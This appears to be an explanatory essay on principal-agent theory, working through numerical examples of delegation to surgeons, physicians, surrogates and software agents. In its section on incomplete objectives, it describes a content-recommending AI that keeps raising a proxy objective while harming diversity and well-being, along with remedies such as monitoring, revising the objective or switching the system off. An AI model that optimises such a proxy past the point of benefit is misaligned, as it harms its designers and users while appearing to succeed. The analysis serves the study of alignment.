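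Suppose the box contains 3 and Bob has ruled out 8. He now thinks it contains −5 or 3, an average of −1. If he adds 4 to that average, he values opening the box at 3 and opens it. If he subtracts 3, he values opening it at −4 and leaves it closed. The table shows what Alice receives in each of the twelve equally likely cases.

| Value in the box | Value Bob rules out | Average of the values left | Alice's payoff if Bob adds 4 | Alice's payoff if Bob subtracts 3 |
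|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 1.5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **12** | **11** |

Delegating is worth (12 + 11)/12 = 23/12 to Alice, and deciding alone is worth 2, or 24/12, so she should keep the decision, though only by a margin of 1/12. The expected losses differ by the same amount. Bob's mistakes lose 5, 5, 3 and 8, for an expected loss of 21/12, while Alice's only mistake, opening a box that contains −5, has an expected loss of 20/12. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion but report a much wider margin, because their total for Bob's gains doesn't match their own table.

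If Bob shared Alice's values, he would open the box unless he had ruled out 8, and she would average 28/12. His information would therefore raise her average by 4/12, but his different values lower it by 5/12. When he adds 4, he opens every box, just as she would, so his information doesn't help her. When he subtracts 3, he opens the box only if he has ruled out −5, and leaves too many good ones closed.

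The difference in values matters only because it is large. If Bob added less than 1 or subtracted less than 1.5, he would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent, and delegation would be worth 28/12, even though he and Alice would still disagree about other boxes. Even when an agent does better than the principal would alone, delegation may not be the best arrangement available. If Bob could prove what he had seen, Alice could make the decision herself and get 28/12 whatever his values.

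### Where the principal's beliefs come from

All these calculations use the principal's own beliefs about the agent. Total trust is a relation between two people's beliefs, so a patient can totally trust a quack. A principal can use the theory to decide what to do given those beliefs, but not to show that the beliefs are right.

The principal doesn't need to know the agent's values exactly, as headquarters did when it set the best cap for a manager of known bias. With a surgeon who knows how hard recovery would be, the patient only has to judge whether the private gain is above 3. If it is, delegation averages 1 instead of 1.75, compared with 1.5 for deciding alone. If *p* is the probability of such a gain, the patient should delegate when

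1.75 − 0.75p > 1.5,

which holds when *p* is below one third. A rough estimate is enough unless it is close to that threshold. But a patient who thinks *p* is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 will expect 1.675 from delegation and get 1.375 on average, less than from deciding alone.

Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both parties are ideal Bayesian reasoners, who update their probabilities correctly on new evidence and always maximise expected utility. They admit that this rarely holds in practice, and that AI systems in particular may have preferences that change with context. They defend the assumption partly as a benchmark and partly because, if delegating everything is hard to justify even with ideal agents, it will be harder with opaque ones. This defence supports their warning about universal delegation better than their case for limited delegation. Limited delegation depends on predicting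 what the agent will do in a certain kind of case, and an agent with unstable preferences may act differently next time.

Principals can learn about an agent from the results of past decisions. Herrmann and colleagues model this as a repeated choice between deciding and delegating, in which the principal sees the payoff each time. They simulate a standard method that picks the option with the higher average payoff so far, after adding an amount that is larger for the option tried less often. In preliminary simulations, the method tended towards the better option, and did so reliably when payoffs didn't vary much. This is expected because each option has a fixed average payoff, which the principal can estimate well with enough trials.

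It can take many trials to tell which arrangement does better. In the example with Alice and Bob, the payoffs range from −5 to 8, but the averages differ by only 1/12. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a common test of whether a result is more than luck, Alice would need about 27,000 rounds of each arrangement. If Bob shared her values, the difference would be 4/12, and about 1,800 rounds of each would be enough. Mistaking 23/12 for 24/12 does little harm, so in everyday decisions a principal often doesn't need to be sure.

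This does not help when a bad decision could be disastrous. An agent who causes a disaster in one decision out of a thousand has about a 90% chance of getting through a hundred decisions without one. If the principal waits for the record to reveal the problem, the disaster will already have happened. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise, and recommend their calculations for one-off or high-impact decisions. But those calculations need probabilities, which must come from something other than the agent's record, such as other principals' experience or what the principal knows about the agent's incentives.

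A good record in one kind of case may also be little evidence of how an agent will choose in another. The surgeon who knows the recovery cost would choose correctly in all four of the original cases whether the private gain was 0 or 2.9, so the patient could not learn which it was from any number of such cases. The patient could learn this only from a new kind of operation, such as one worth −2 to the patient, which the surgeon would perform only if the gain were 2.9.

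The principal also needs to be more certain about the agent when the stakes are higher. If a surgeon with a private gain above 3 would reduce the patient's average to −8 instead of 1, the patient should delegate only when *p* is below about 1 in 40, instead of 1 in 3.

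## Which benefits and costs the agent should count

An agent can be loyal and well informed and still choose badly by considering only part of what the principal cares about. Suppose the surgeon in the operation example has no private gain and knows both the odds of success and how hard recovery would be, but believes that a surgeon's job is to relieve the condition, and so ignores recovery. Relief is worth 5 on average even when the prospects are poor, so this surgeon operates on everybody. The patient then averages 1, which is less than the 1.5 from deciding alone and the 1.75 from the fully informed choice.

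A surgeon who merely underrates the burden of recovery may do no harm. The only patients who should decline the operation are those with an expected relief of 5 and a recovery burden of 8. A surgeon who counts two thirds of that burden compares 5 with 5.33 and correctly declines to operate. One who counts half of it compares 5 with 4, operates, and does as badly as a surgeon who ignores recovery. The agent therefore doesn't need precise weights, but has to know which benefits and burdens to count and roughly how much each matters.

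### What patients value besides health

In 1993, the health economists Gavin Mooney and Mandy Ryan argued that health care can't be efficient unless someone knows the utility functions of both patients and clinicians. Davis and McMaster (2005), in *The Individual in Mainstream Health Economics*, recount Mooney and Ryan's worry that clinicians may misjudge what patients want and may, out of a desire to do good, overstate what treatment can do. Ryan (1994), in *Agency in Health Care*, called for research on what patients and doctors value, and thought economists had much to learn about this from sociologists.

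Patients may value information for its own sake, because it relieves the distress of not knowing what lies ahead. This can change whether a consultation is worth its cost. The earlier conversation cost the patient 0.4 and improved a loyal surgeon's decision by 0.25. If it also relieved the patient's worry, and that relief was worth 0.2, the total benefit would be 0.45 and the conversation would be worth having.

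Patients may also care about their dignity, the time and money that treatment takes, and who is responsible for the decision. Informing the patient and informing the surgeon were equally good in the earlier result, with an average of 1.75 either way, but this no longer holds if the patient cares about who is responsible. A patient who loses 0.3 by having to decide gets only 1.45, less than the 1.5 from a surgeon who guesses, while a patient who gains 0.3 from being in charge gets 2.05. The fully informed choice therefore has to cover how the decision is made as well as which treatment results.

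Many patients seem not to want responsibility for choosing their treatment. *Agency in health care* (1998), a study of general practice, estimated how much patients valued different features of a consultation. They cared most about being able to talk to the doctor and least about who chose the treatment. They preferred more information to less, but only women and highly qualified respondents preferred to choose for themselves. *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* observes that physicians often propose only the treatment they think best, and that many patients accept this or even want it. These patients may dislike deciding, or they may expect to decide badly because they have learned too little. A fuller explanation from the physician would help only those who expect to decide badly.

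Asking patients what is important to them doesn't reveal their utility functions. *Comparative analysis of inflammatory bowel disease (IBD) patient- and service-reported quality* reports a British survey in which more than 12,000 people with the disease rated the importance of six aspects of care from 0 to 100. The median rating was 94 for communication, 93 for access to care, 89 each for information, empowerment and support with well-being, and 75 for research. An agent choosing between a quick appointment and a long one learns little from these ratings, because the respondents didn't have to give up any of one thing to get more of another.

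Choice experiments require people to make such trade-offs. In *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, 333 people with an average age of 70 chose between treatments with different effects. Two more years of life raised a treatment's appeal by 0.46 on the statistical model's scale. Depending on others and living in a nursing home each lowered it significantly, one of them by 0.76. A physician who maximised life expectancy would therefore choose wrongly for many of these people. The exact weights may be unreliable, though, because five more years of life had no significant effect, which is odd if two more years did.

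### Do physicians count the patient's money?

The model of physician loyalty described earlier gives no weight to the patient's bill. The physician would choose a treatment that adds 2 to the patient's health even if it cost the patient the equivalent of 3. Ge, Godager and Wang (2022), in *Exploring physician agency under demand‐side cost sharing*, contrast this with Farley's 1986 model, in which the physician cares about the patient's overall utility. The two models agree only when insurance covers the entire cost. Ellis and McGuire defended the health-only model on the grounds that medical ethics, reputation and malpractice claims all concern health. Others have noted that the Hippocratic Oath doesn't oblige physicians to save the patient's money.

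Evidence from actual prescriptions is mixed. Ge and colleagues cite a study by Lundin in which patients who paid more out of pocket were more likely to get generic rather than brand-name drugs. But Hellerstein found no strong evidence that insurance affected the prescribing of generics. In a field experiment in China, Lu found that doctors wrote significantly more expensive prescriptions for insured patients when the doctors profited from the sale. It is hard to tell from such data whether the doctor or the patient chose the drug, and doctors may also think the expensive drug is better.

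To remove these ambiguities, Ge and colleagues ran an experiment with 202 medical students at Shandong University in April 2017. Each student played a physician and made 23 choices between two treatments for a patient who had 50 yuan (about $7.55) and incomplete insurance. For each treatment, the student saw three amounts, each between 5 and 40 yuan: the student's own profit, the patient's health benefit, and the money the patient would have left after paying.

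The students' choices affected a real patient, whom the researchers had picked at random from a list of seriously ill people at a nearby hospital. No participant played the patient. The researchers also picked one of the 23 rounds at random and added up what all the students had chosen in it. The total health benefit, 6,080 yuan, went into the patient's hospital account, where it could be spent only on treatment. The total left after payment, 4,635 yuan, went to the same patient in cash. The students kept their own profit from one decision and received 25 yuan for their time.

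Most students considered the patient's cash as well as the patient's health and their own profit. In the simplest statistical model, the weights were 1.40 for a yuan of health benefit, 0.67 for a yuan of the patient's cash, and 0.53 for a yuan of the student's own profit. In a more flexible model, which fitted the choices better, the median student would take about two yuan of cash from the patient to provide one more yuan of health benefit, and would give up roughly one yuan of profit to leave the patient one more yuan in cash.

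The students also differed from each other. When Ge and colleagues sorted them into four groups, about 10% put the most weight on their own profit and showed no significant concern for the patient's cash. Another 32% cared most about the patient's health but put their own profit ahead of the patient's cash. The other 57% cared least about their own profit.

This is good evidence that many future physicians count the patient's money, but it doesn't show that they weigh it correctly. The patient at the hospital could spend cash on anything, including treatment, so a yuan in cash was worth at least as much to that patient as a yuan in the hospital account. Suppose one treatment provides 20 yuan of health benefit and leaves 30 in cash, while another provides 30 and leaves 15. The median student, who gives a yuan of health benefit twice the weight of a yuan in cash, prefers the second, since 2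 × 30 + 15 = 75 and 2 × 20 + 30 = 70. The patient would have been better off with the first, because they could have spent 10 yuan of the cash on treatment and had the same health benefit with 5 yuan more in cash. The students may have been thinking of the imaginary treatment, whose benefits money couldn't replace, but even a loyal agent who chooses this way leaves the actual patient worse off.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Paying money into a hospital account differs from treating someone, and it may replace money that the patient would have paid anyway. The patient's gain depended on the whole group, so individual students may have cared more or less than a physician would. The imaginary patient accepted whatever the student chose, so the results apply best where physicians decide alone. The participants were students, mostly in their third or fourth year, whose income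 did not yet depend on treating patients.

### Harm to other people

A treatment can also affect people other than the patient, such as a daughter who gives up work to care for the patient, or a stranger who needed the same operating theatre. By definition, a perfect agent gives these effects the same weight as the fully informed principal would. Suppose an operation is worth 1 to the patient but causes someone else a loss of 3. If the patient weighs other people's losses one fifth as heavily as their own, the operation has a net value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and they want it. If they weigh those losses more than one third as heavily, they don't. A physician who refuses to operate in the first case may be acting well, but isn't acting as the patient's perfect agent.

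Economists can include such concern in the utility function as a "caring externality", the benefit people get from knowing that others can obtain health care whether or not they can pay. Davis and McMaster object that this concern lasts only as long as the preference does. If people learned something distasteful about those who receive the care, their concern might shrink, and less care would then be optimal in the model. Davis and McMaster think care involves obligations, which people don't trade against other things they want. They also doubt that a consultation ever concerns only two people, because patients have families and clinicians belong to teams. When a patient or a clinician says what "we" will do, they commit themselves to something that these other people could accept.

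A hospital or a legislature can respect both sides of this argument by treating harm to others as a constraint on the physician's choices. McGuire, whose survey Davis and McMaster discuss, observes that health economists could treat ethics this way, although most treat it as something a physician trades against income. The hospital or legislature can rule out options that hurt other people too much, as a delegating principal rules out options in advance, and let the physician serve the patient within those limits. The physician is then a perfect agent only for choices the rules allow, but patients know whose interests the physician is serving.

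### Several tasks and one measure

An agent willing to count every benefit and cost may still neglect some of them if the principal can measure and reward only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the linear contract to agents with several tasks. They used this extension to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage, even where employers can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

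Their opening example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing to drill the basic skills that tests measure. Some teachers also cheat. In 1989, a school in South Carolina caught a teacher giving her pupils the answers to a state test.

Suppose there are two tasks, and the agent's cost depends only on the total effort. With pay rates α₁ and α₂, the agent chooses the efforts t₁ and t₂ that maximise

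α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

If the principal can't measure the second task, its bonus rate α₂ has to be zero. An agent who moves an hour of effort from the second task to the first then loses nothing and earns α₁, so any bonus on the first task makes the agent abandon the second. With a fixed wage, both rates are zero, and the agent has no reason to favour either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract. More generally, rewarding one activity becomes less attractive as the other activities competing for the agent's time get harder to measure.

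To see the size of the loss, suppose a teacher has one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and effort *e* on either task produces a value of √e. If the school pays for only one task, the teacher spends all their effort on it and produces √1 = 1. If the school pays a fixed wage and asks for an even split, the teacher produces √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. A bonus for the first task could match this only if it doubled the teacher's total effort, since √2 is also about 1.41.

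The fixed wage works only if the teacher will work without a bonus. A teacher who did nothing without one would produce 0, and the school would do better to pay for test scores and accept 1. The school could also look for a way to reward the neglected task. If it paid half as much for value produced in the second task as in the first, the teacher would split the effort 0.8 to 0.2 and produce 1.34. As with the surgeon who counts two thirds of the cost of recovery, giving the neglected task too little weight does much less harm than giving it none.

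Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to a second worker, with weak ones. Under their assumptions, just one person should be responsible for each task. The employer can also restrict employees' other activities during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that these limits should be stricter for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to attend to the firm's business.

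There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when part of a representative's performance is hard to measure. Franchise owners also have strong incentives, while managers of identical company-owned shops receive no incentive pay.

Splitting the job is less useful when the principal delegates a single decision. A school can have one teacher for basic skills and another for essays, but whoever decides whether to operate on a patient has to weigh both the relief the operation would bring and the recovery.

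### An objective that leaves something out

Designers of software agents must specify what the software should pursue, but they can't list everything they care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such objectives to contracts, which nearly always fail to cover some situations because covering them all would be impossible or too expensive. It argues that designers should expect the machine's objective to differ from what people want, and plan for the difference instead of treating it as a mistake to eliminate. Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately, expecting a court with better information to fill them later.

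Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model how much harm a gap in the agent's objective can do. In their model, the world has L attributes and the principal wants more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything. The principal gives the agent an objective that covers only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The agent then changes the world step by step to raise this objective as far as it can.

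Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, then raises revenue and engagement together.

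| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | The system's objective | Total value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Pursuing the incomplete objective helps the designer at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Past the point that is best for the designer, every further rise in the objective does harm, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start. A designer who watched only the objective would miss this, because the objective keeps rising.

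In this example the loss is small, because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity and well-being below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility *u*, the possible states at least as good as *u* must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If the first condition holds, then for every *u*, however low, there is a threshold B such that complete optimisation leaves the principal no better off than *u* if an omitted attribute can fall below B.

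This holds from any starting point and for any way of pursuing any continuous objective that rises with each attribute it covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, an agent can pursue some incomplete objective to the end while repeatedly returning the principal to at least *u*.

Suppose shortages of two goods each cause a harm of 1. Adding a unit of a good halves the harm from its shortage, and removing a unit doubles it. The agent can only move units between the two goods, and it counts only the harm from the first good's shortage, so it moves units from the second good to the first. Moving three units raises the total harm from 2 to 1/8 + 8, or about 8.1. Moving ten raises it to about 1,024, and the harm grows without limit if the agent can keep taking from the second good. If it could take only one unit, the total harm would be at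 most 1/2 + 2 = 2.5.

The result would be different if the principal always valued a unit of the first good at 2 and a unit of the second at 1. Every unit moved would then bring a net gain of 1, and the agent could ignore the second good forever without doing harm. The theorem therefore depends on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the benefit the principal gets from a little more of it, divided by the resources that increase takes up. The compactness condition holds if benefits and resource use both add up across attributes, resource use doesn't shrink towards zero, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as there is more of it.

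An agent with few options can't do this kind of damage. The surgeon who ignores recovery can only operate or not, so the patient's average falls only to 1. But suppose the surgeon could also perform a more radical operation that brings 0.1 more relief and makes recovery 20 worse. The surgeon would choose it every time, and the patient's average would fall to −18.9. Giving more options to an agent with an incomplete objective can therefore make delegation worse, even though it would help a perfect agent.

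### How to limit the damage

If the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in the objective is also a gain for the principal, provided the objective weighs the listed attributes correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard, since the agent has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The principal can instead check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the agent a new objective or switch it off. This isn't enough if the agent might destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in its objective, because then the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces attributes omitted from its objective only to increase those included in it.

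With an efficient agent, the principal should list the attributes with the highest sensitivities. In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its amount. It starts at 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the designer is right to begin with revenue and engagement. When all four amounts reach 5, every sensitivity is 1/10 and the designer should stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such steps always improve the outcome if the agent doesn't change the world too quickly for the principal to react.

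This method alone doesn't always reach the best state, but it does when combined with the earlier restriction, if there are diminishing returns. At each step, the principal lists only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent leaves the others alone. For example, the designer could have the system trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, and then trade well-being for engagement.

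A principal could also limit how hard the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces this approach through several earlier works, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. A fixed wage similarly gives a human agent less reason to push any one measure to the limit.

These remedies require the principal to observe every attribute, including those too hard to put in the objective, and to know which matter most at the moment. A patient can do some of this by returning for a check-up and saying that the tablets work but cause too much drowsiness. This is much harder when the harm appears slowly or the treatment is irreversible.

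### Is there a fact about what an informed principal would want?

An objective can be incomplete only if there is a complete set of preferences to compare it with. Philosophers have looked for this set in the preferences people would have if they knew more. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what an improved version of that person would want for them. This ideal adviser knows everything about the person and their circumstances, pictures it vividly, and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Norlin (1995) explains that the adviser must both imagine and intellectually understand the different ways the person's life might go.

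In economic terms, the adviser is a perfect agent for a person's whole life. The adviser considers what would be good for the actual person, rather than what the adviser would want in the person's place. For example, an adviser who knows every road has no use for a map, but would want someone who is lost to have one.

Some everyday cases make the idea attractive. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes a thirsty person who wants to drink from a glass until they learn that it contains poison. Another person wants to see a man hanged until they learn that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In both cases, the later desire seems better because it rests on better information.

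The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that this doesn't extend to complete information about every possible life. People can learn some things about a life only by living it, so the adviser would need something like first-hand experience of every life. But each experience changes how a person responds to the next. Someone who has lived in twenty countries can't feel what it is like to have known only one village, and that may be part of what makes life in the village good. Sobel concluded that the limits on people's knowledge help shape their ability to value things, and the ideal adviser has no such limits. Forgetting each life before trying the next would keep the experiences separate, but the adviser would still have to recall them all together to compare them.

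Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Each choice leads someone to love and hate different things, and in a sense to become a different person. Rosati questions why people should listen to an adviser whose knowledge has changed the adviser's personality. A devout person might learn that their fully informed self would find prayer tedious, and reasonably reply that this is no reason to stop praying. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to their own.

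Rosati also argues that the theory identifies people with their current motives, and so can't account for someone who wants to become a different kind of person. Beaulieu (1997) replies that such personal ideals are among a person's motives, so the adviser can take them into account. This reply works for someone who already wishes to be more patient or more devout, but it works less well when two such ideals conflict, because the adviser needs some way to choose between them.

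One solution is to say that desires should follow what is good instead of determining it. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) attributes a view of this kind to James Griffin, who held that it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable. But an agent who adopted this standard would need to know what is valuable, which may differ from what the principal wants. A physician who adopted it would be closer to the paternalistic doctor than to the perfect agent of health economics.

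### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul raised a related problem for rational choice in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and change what they care about. Paul argues that people can't judge beforehand what such an experience will be like for them. Even if they could, they would have to decide whether to rely on their current preferences or those they would have afterwards.

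In the operation example, the choice can depend on whether we count the patient's present or later preferences. Suppose the patient has an even chance of relief worth 10, and now regards life after the operation as a loss of 8. The operation is worth 5 − 8 = −3, so the patient declines. But everyone who has the operation gets used to that life and comes to regard it as a loss of only 4. By those later preferences, the operation is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so the patient should accept.

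In the notation used earlier, the fully informed choice F(s, k) depends on a single set of preferences, *k*. Here *k* depends on the option chosen, so the formula gives two answers. A weighted average doesn't avoid the problem. If the later preferences have a weight of *w*, the operation is worth

−3(1 − w) + w = 4w − 3,

which is positive only if *w* is above 0.75. No medical fact determines *w*. How often people's preferences really change like this is a matter for measurement, but it takes only one such case to show that full information doesn't always pick out a single choice.

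### Only the relevant information

A defender of the perfect agent can reply that the critics set an impossible standard that nobody needs to meet. Information is relevant to a decision only if it could change which option the person would choose. The thirsty person has to learn one fact about the liquid, not what every possible life would be like. The patient deciding on surgery needs at most the chance of success and an idea of the recovery. If the burden of recovery is 4, the patient should have the surgery whether the chance of success is 0.5 or 0.9, and so doesn't need to know which it is.

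This reply works for most of the decisions that people delegate to experts. When a financial adviser compares two funds with different fees, the funds differ in a few respects that the client already understands, and the client will care about roughly the same things whichever fund the adviser picks. The adviser doesn't have to know whether the client would have been happier living a very different life. In such cases the fully informed choice is clear enough to use as a standard.

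It can be hard to know in advance which information is relevant, and having only some of it may lead to a worse choice than having none. A patient who faces a hard recovery would decline an operation on the average odds, but accept it on learning that the chance of success is 0.9, which makes the operation worth 1. If there is also a complication that lowers this value by 2, to -1, the patient was right to decline at first. So when the agent finds a fact that changes the patient's mind, it still has to judge whether anything unknown would change it back.

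Some people also want not to know. A patient may prefer to spend their last year without hearing how long they are likely to live, although the prognosis matters to the choice of treatment. A physician who knows the prognosis and the patient's wishes can choose the right treatment without telling the patient the prognosis. The patient couldn't choose well alone without learning it, so explaining everything and leaving the choice to them would take away something they wanted.

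The reply fails when the missing information is what it would be like to live with the result. This matters to someone choosing between a religious and a secular life, or to a patient considering an operation that will permanently change how they live. An agent can collect reports from people who have made each choice, but those people have since adapted to what they chose. Suppose patients who have the operation come to count its consequences as a loss of 4, while those who decline continue to expect a loss of 8. If the operation's benefit is 5, the patients who accepted value their decision at 1, and those who declined believe they avoided a net loss of 3. Both groups would recommend what they did, so an agent who surveyed them all would still not know which option to choose for the next patient.

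## How well agents know what their principals want

An agent who considers the right benefits and drawbacks can still misjudge how much each matters to the principal. Relatives who decide for unconscious patients are a good first test, because most have known the patient for years and have little to gain from choosing one treatment over another. If even they often choose wrongly, conflicts of interest can't be the only obstacle.

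### Relatives who decide for patients

Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when key decisions are due. Many have left no written instructions, and the instructions that exist are often too vague to help. Most American states then direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, who has to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under this rule, known as substituted judgment, the surrogate is supposed to act as a perfect agent.

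Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate chose correctly, so they have mostly studied people who can still decide. They describe an imaginary situation, such as a coma after a major stroke with little hope of recovery, and ask whether the person would want doctors to restart their heart if it stopped. Separately, they ask the surrogate to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a systematic review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time.

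Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate at predicting the patients' wishes than those assigned by law, and neither were surrogates who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient. Several studies found that physicians were even less accurate than surrogates.

In the operation example, a surgeon who misjudged how hard recovery would be on the patient one time in four did no better than one who never asked. Reports that were right only 68% of the time would therefore be useless. A surgeon who believed them would average 1.43, compared with 1.5 for one who ignored them.

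The review's main weakness is that its scenarios were hypothetical. More than 90% of them also involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the results may not apply to everyday decisions. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that real surrogates do worse, because they are under stress and must interpret complicated medical facts.

### Are surrogates no better than chance?

Some later papers describe the surrogates' record more harshly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) write in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that surrogate accuracy "seems to hover around chance". Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates are wrong in one third to one half of cases, a range that would match a coin toss only at its upper end.

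The review doesn't support the claim that surrogates hover around chance. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time, and surrogates beat that by 18 percentage points, which is about 18 times the standard error even if each of the 2,595 pairs counts as a single observation. The claim may be closer to the truth for the hardest cases, since Earp and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

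Random guessing is a poor baseline for judging how well agents predict their principals' preferences, because many preferences are easy to guess. In one American survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who predicted refusal for every respondent would have been right 75% of the time.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no overall advantage over a rule that treats everybody alike.

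These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%. Shalowitz and colleagues also had to interpret vague descriptions, such as recovery being "unlikely", before they could apply the rule. The rule and the surrogates were equally accurate, but they may have been right about different patients. A relative may know that a patient would want treatment even in a coma, and the rule would always get that patient wrong.

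### Preferences that change

Surrogates also have to predict preferences that may change. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. If that figure applied generally, a surrogate who remembered exactly what the patient once said would be right about the patient's current wishes only about 70% of the time. That is hardly better than the 68% accuracy of surrogates' guesses, though the figures come from different studies and are only roughly comparable.

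Part of the surrogates' 32% error rate may reflect patients' own uncertainty. A patient who is undecided about a ventilator may say yes on one day and no on another. If the study records a no, a surrogate who predicted yes is counted as wrong, even if the surrogate understands the patient perfectly well.

Even preferences that patients have stated clearly may not reach the people who act on them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review article, cites a study at several hospitals in which the care orders in patients' medical records agreed with their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. These patients had already said what they wanted, so better prediction would not have solved the problem.

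### What hospital staff think mothers want

Doctors and nurses know less about any one patient than relatives do, but they see many more patients. In *What women want when they need medical treatment*, Neuman and Neuman (2008) tested whether staff in Israeli maternity wards knew what new mothers cared about. The 323 mothers in the study made 2,099 choices, each between two imaginary wards. The wards differed in the professionalism of the doctor, the attitude of the staff, how much information staff gave, the travel time from home, and the number of beds per room.

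The mothers cared most about professionalism, followed closely by attitude, then information and travel time. The number of beds had no significant effect, and the mothers did not significantly prefer even a private room to a room for three.

Thirty doctors and nurses then filled in the same questionnaires, choosing as they thought the mothers would. In their 360 answers, the type of room mattered most, and a private room counted for much more than the professionalism of the staff. The mothers had ranked the type of room last. The doctors and nurses also seriously underestimated how much the mothers valued information.

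The staff were predicting the choices of mothers in general, so this doesn't show how well they understand an individual woman. The sample of staff was small, and each person answered about 12 questions, so a few people with unusual views could have affected the result. But an error about the average patient is still worrying, because more experience with patients had not corrected it, and a hospital that acted on it would pay for private rooms when most mothers would rather have better-informed conversations.

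An error shared by the whole staff is also easier to fix than a relative's error about one person, because a hospital can survey its patients and tell the staff the results. Neuman and Neuman think awareness and perhaps some training would be enough. The survey would have to separate groups of patients, since women with higher incomes or an academic education valued a private room more.

The timing of the hospital's question would also matter. Women in antenatal classes who were expecting their first child ranked the room highest, much as the staff did, while women who had given birth did not. Having more than one child made no further difference. Neuman found the same pattern when the study included breast cancer patients. Experiencing the event changed what people valued, but how much experience they had did not matter. A midwife who carefully asks a woman expecting her first child what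 she wants may therefore learn preferences that the woman will give up within days.

### Predicting preferences with software

If a simple rule can predict patients' wishes as accurately as relatives can, a better rule might be more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a computer program that would look up what similar people want in similar circumstances. In their example, a well-educated 70-year-old Native American man with severe Alzheimer's disease catches pneumonia. If 90% of similar men say they would refuse antibiotics in that situation, he probably would too. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor, which would use a large survey to relate people's treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, sex and religion.

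As Funer and Hempeler explain, Rid and Wendler suggested several ways to use its predictions. The predictions could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, or they could settle the decision unless a relative objected, or unless there was a compelling reason to think that the prediction conflicted with the patient's values.

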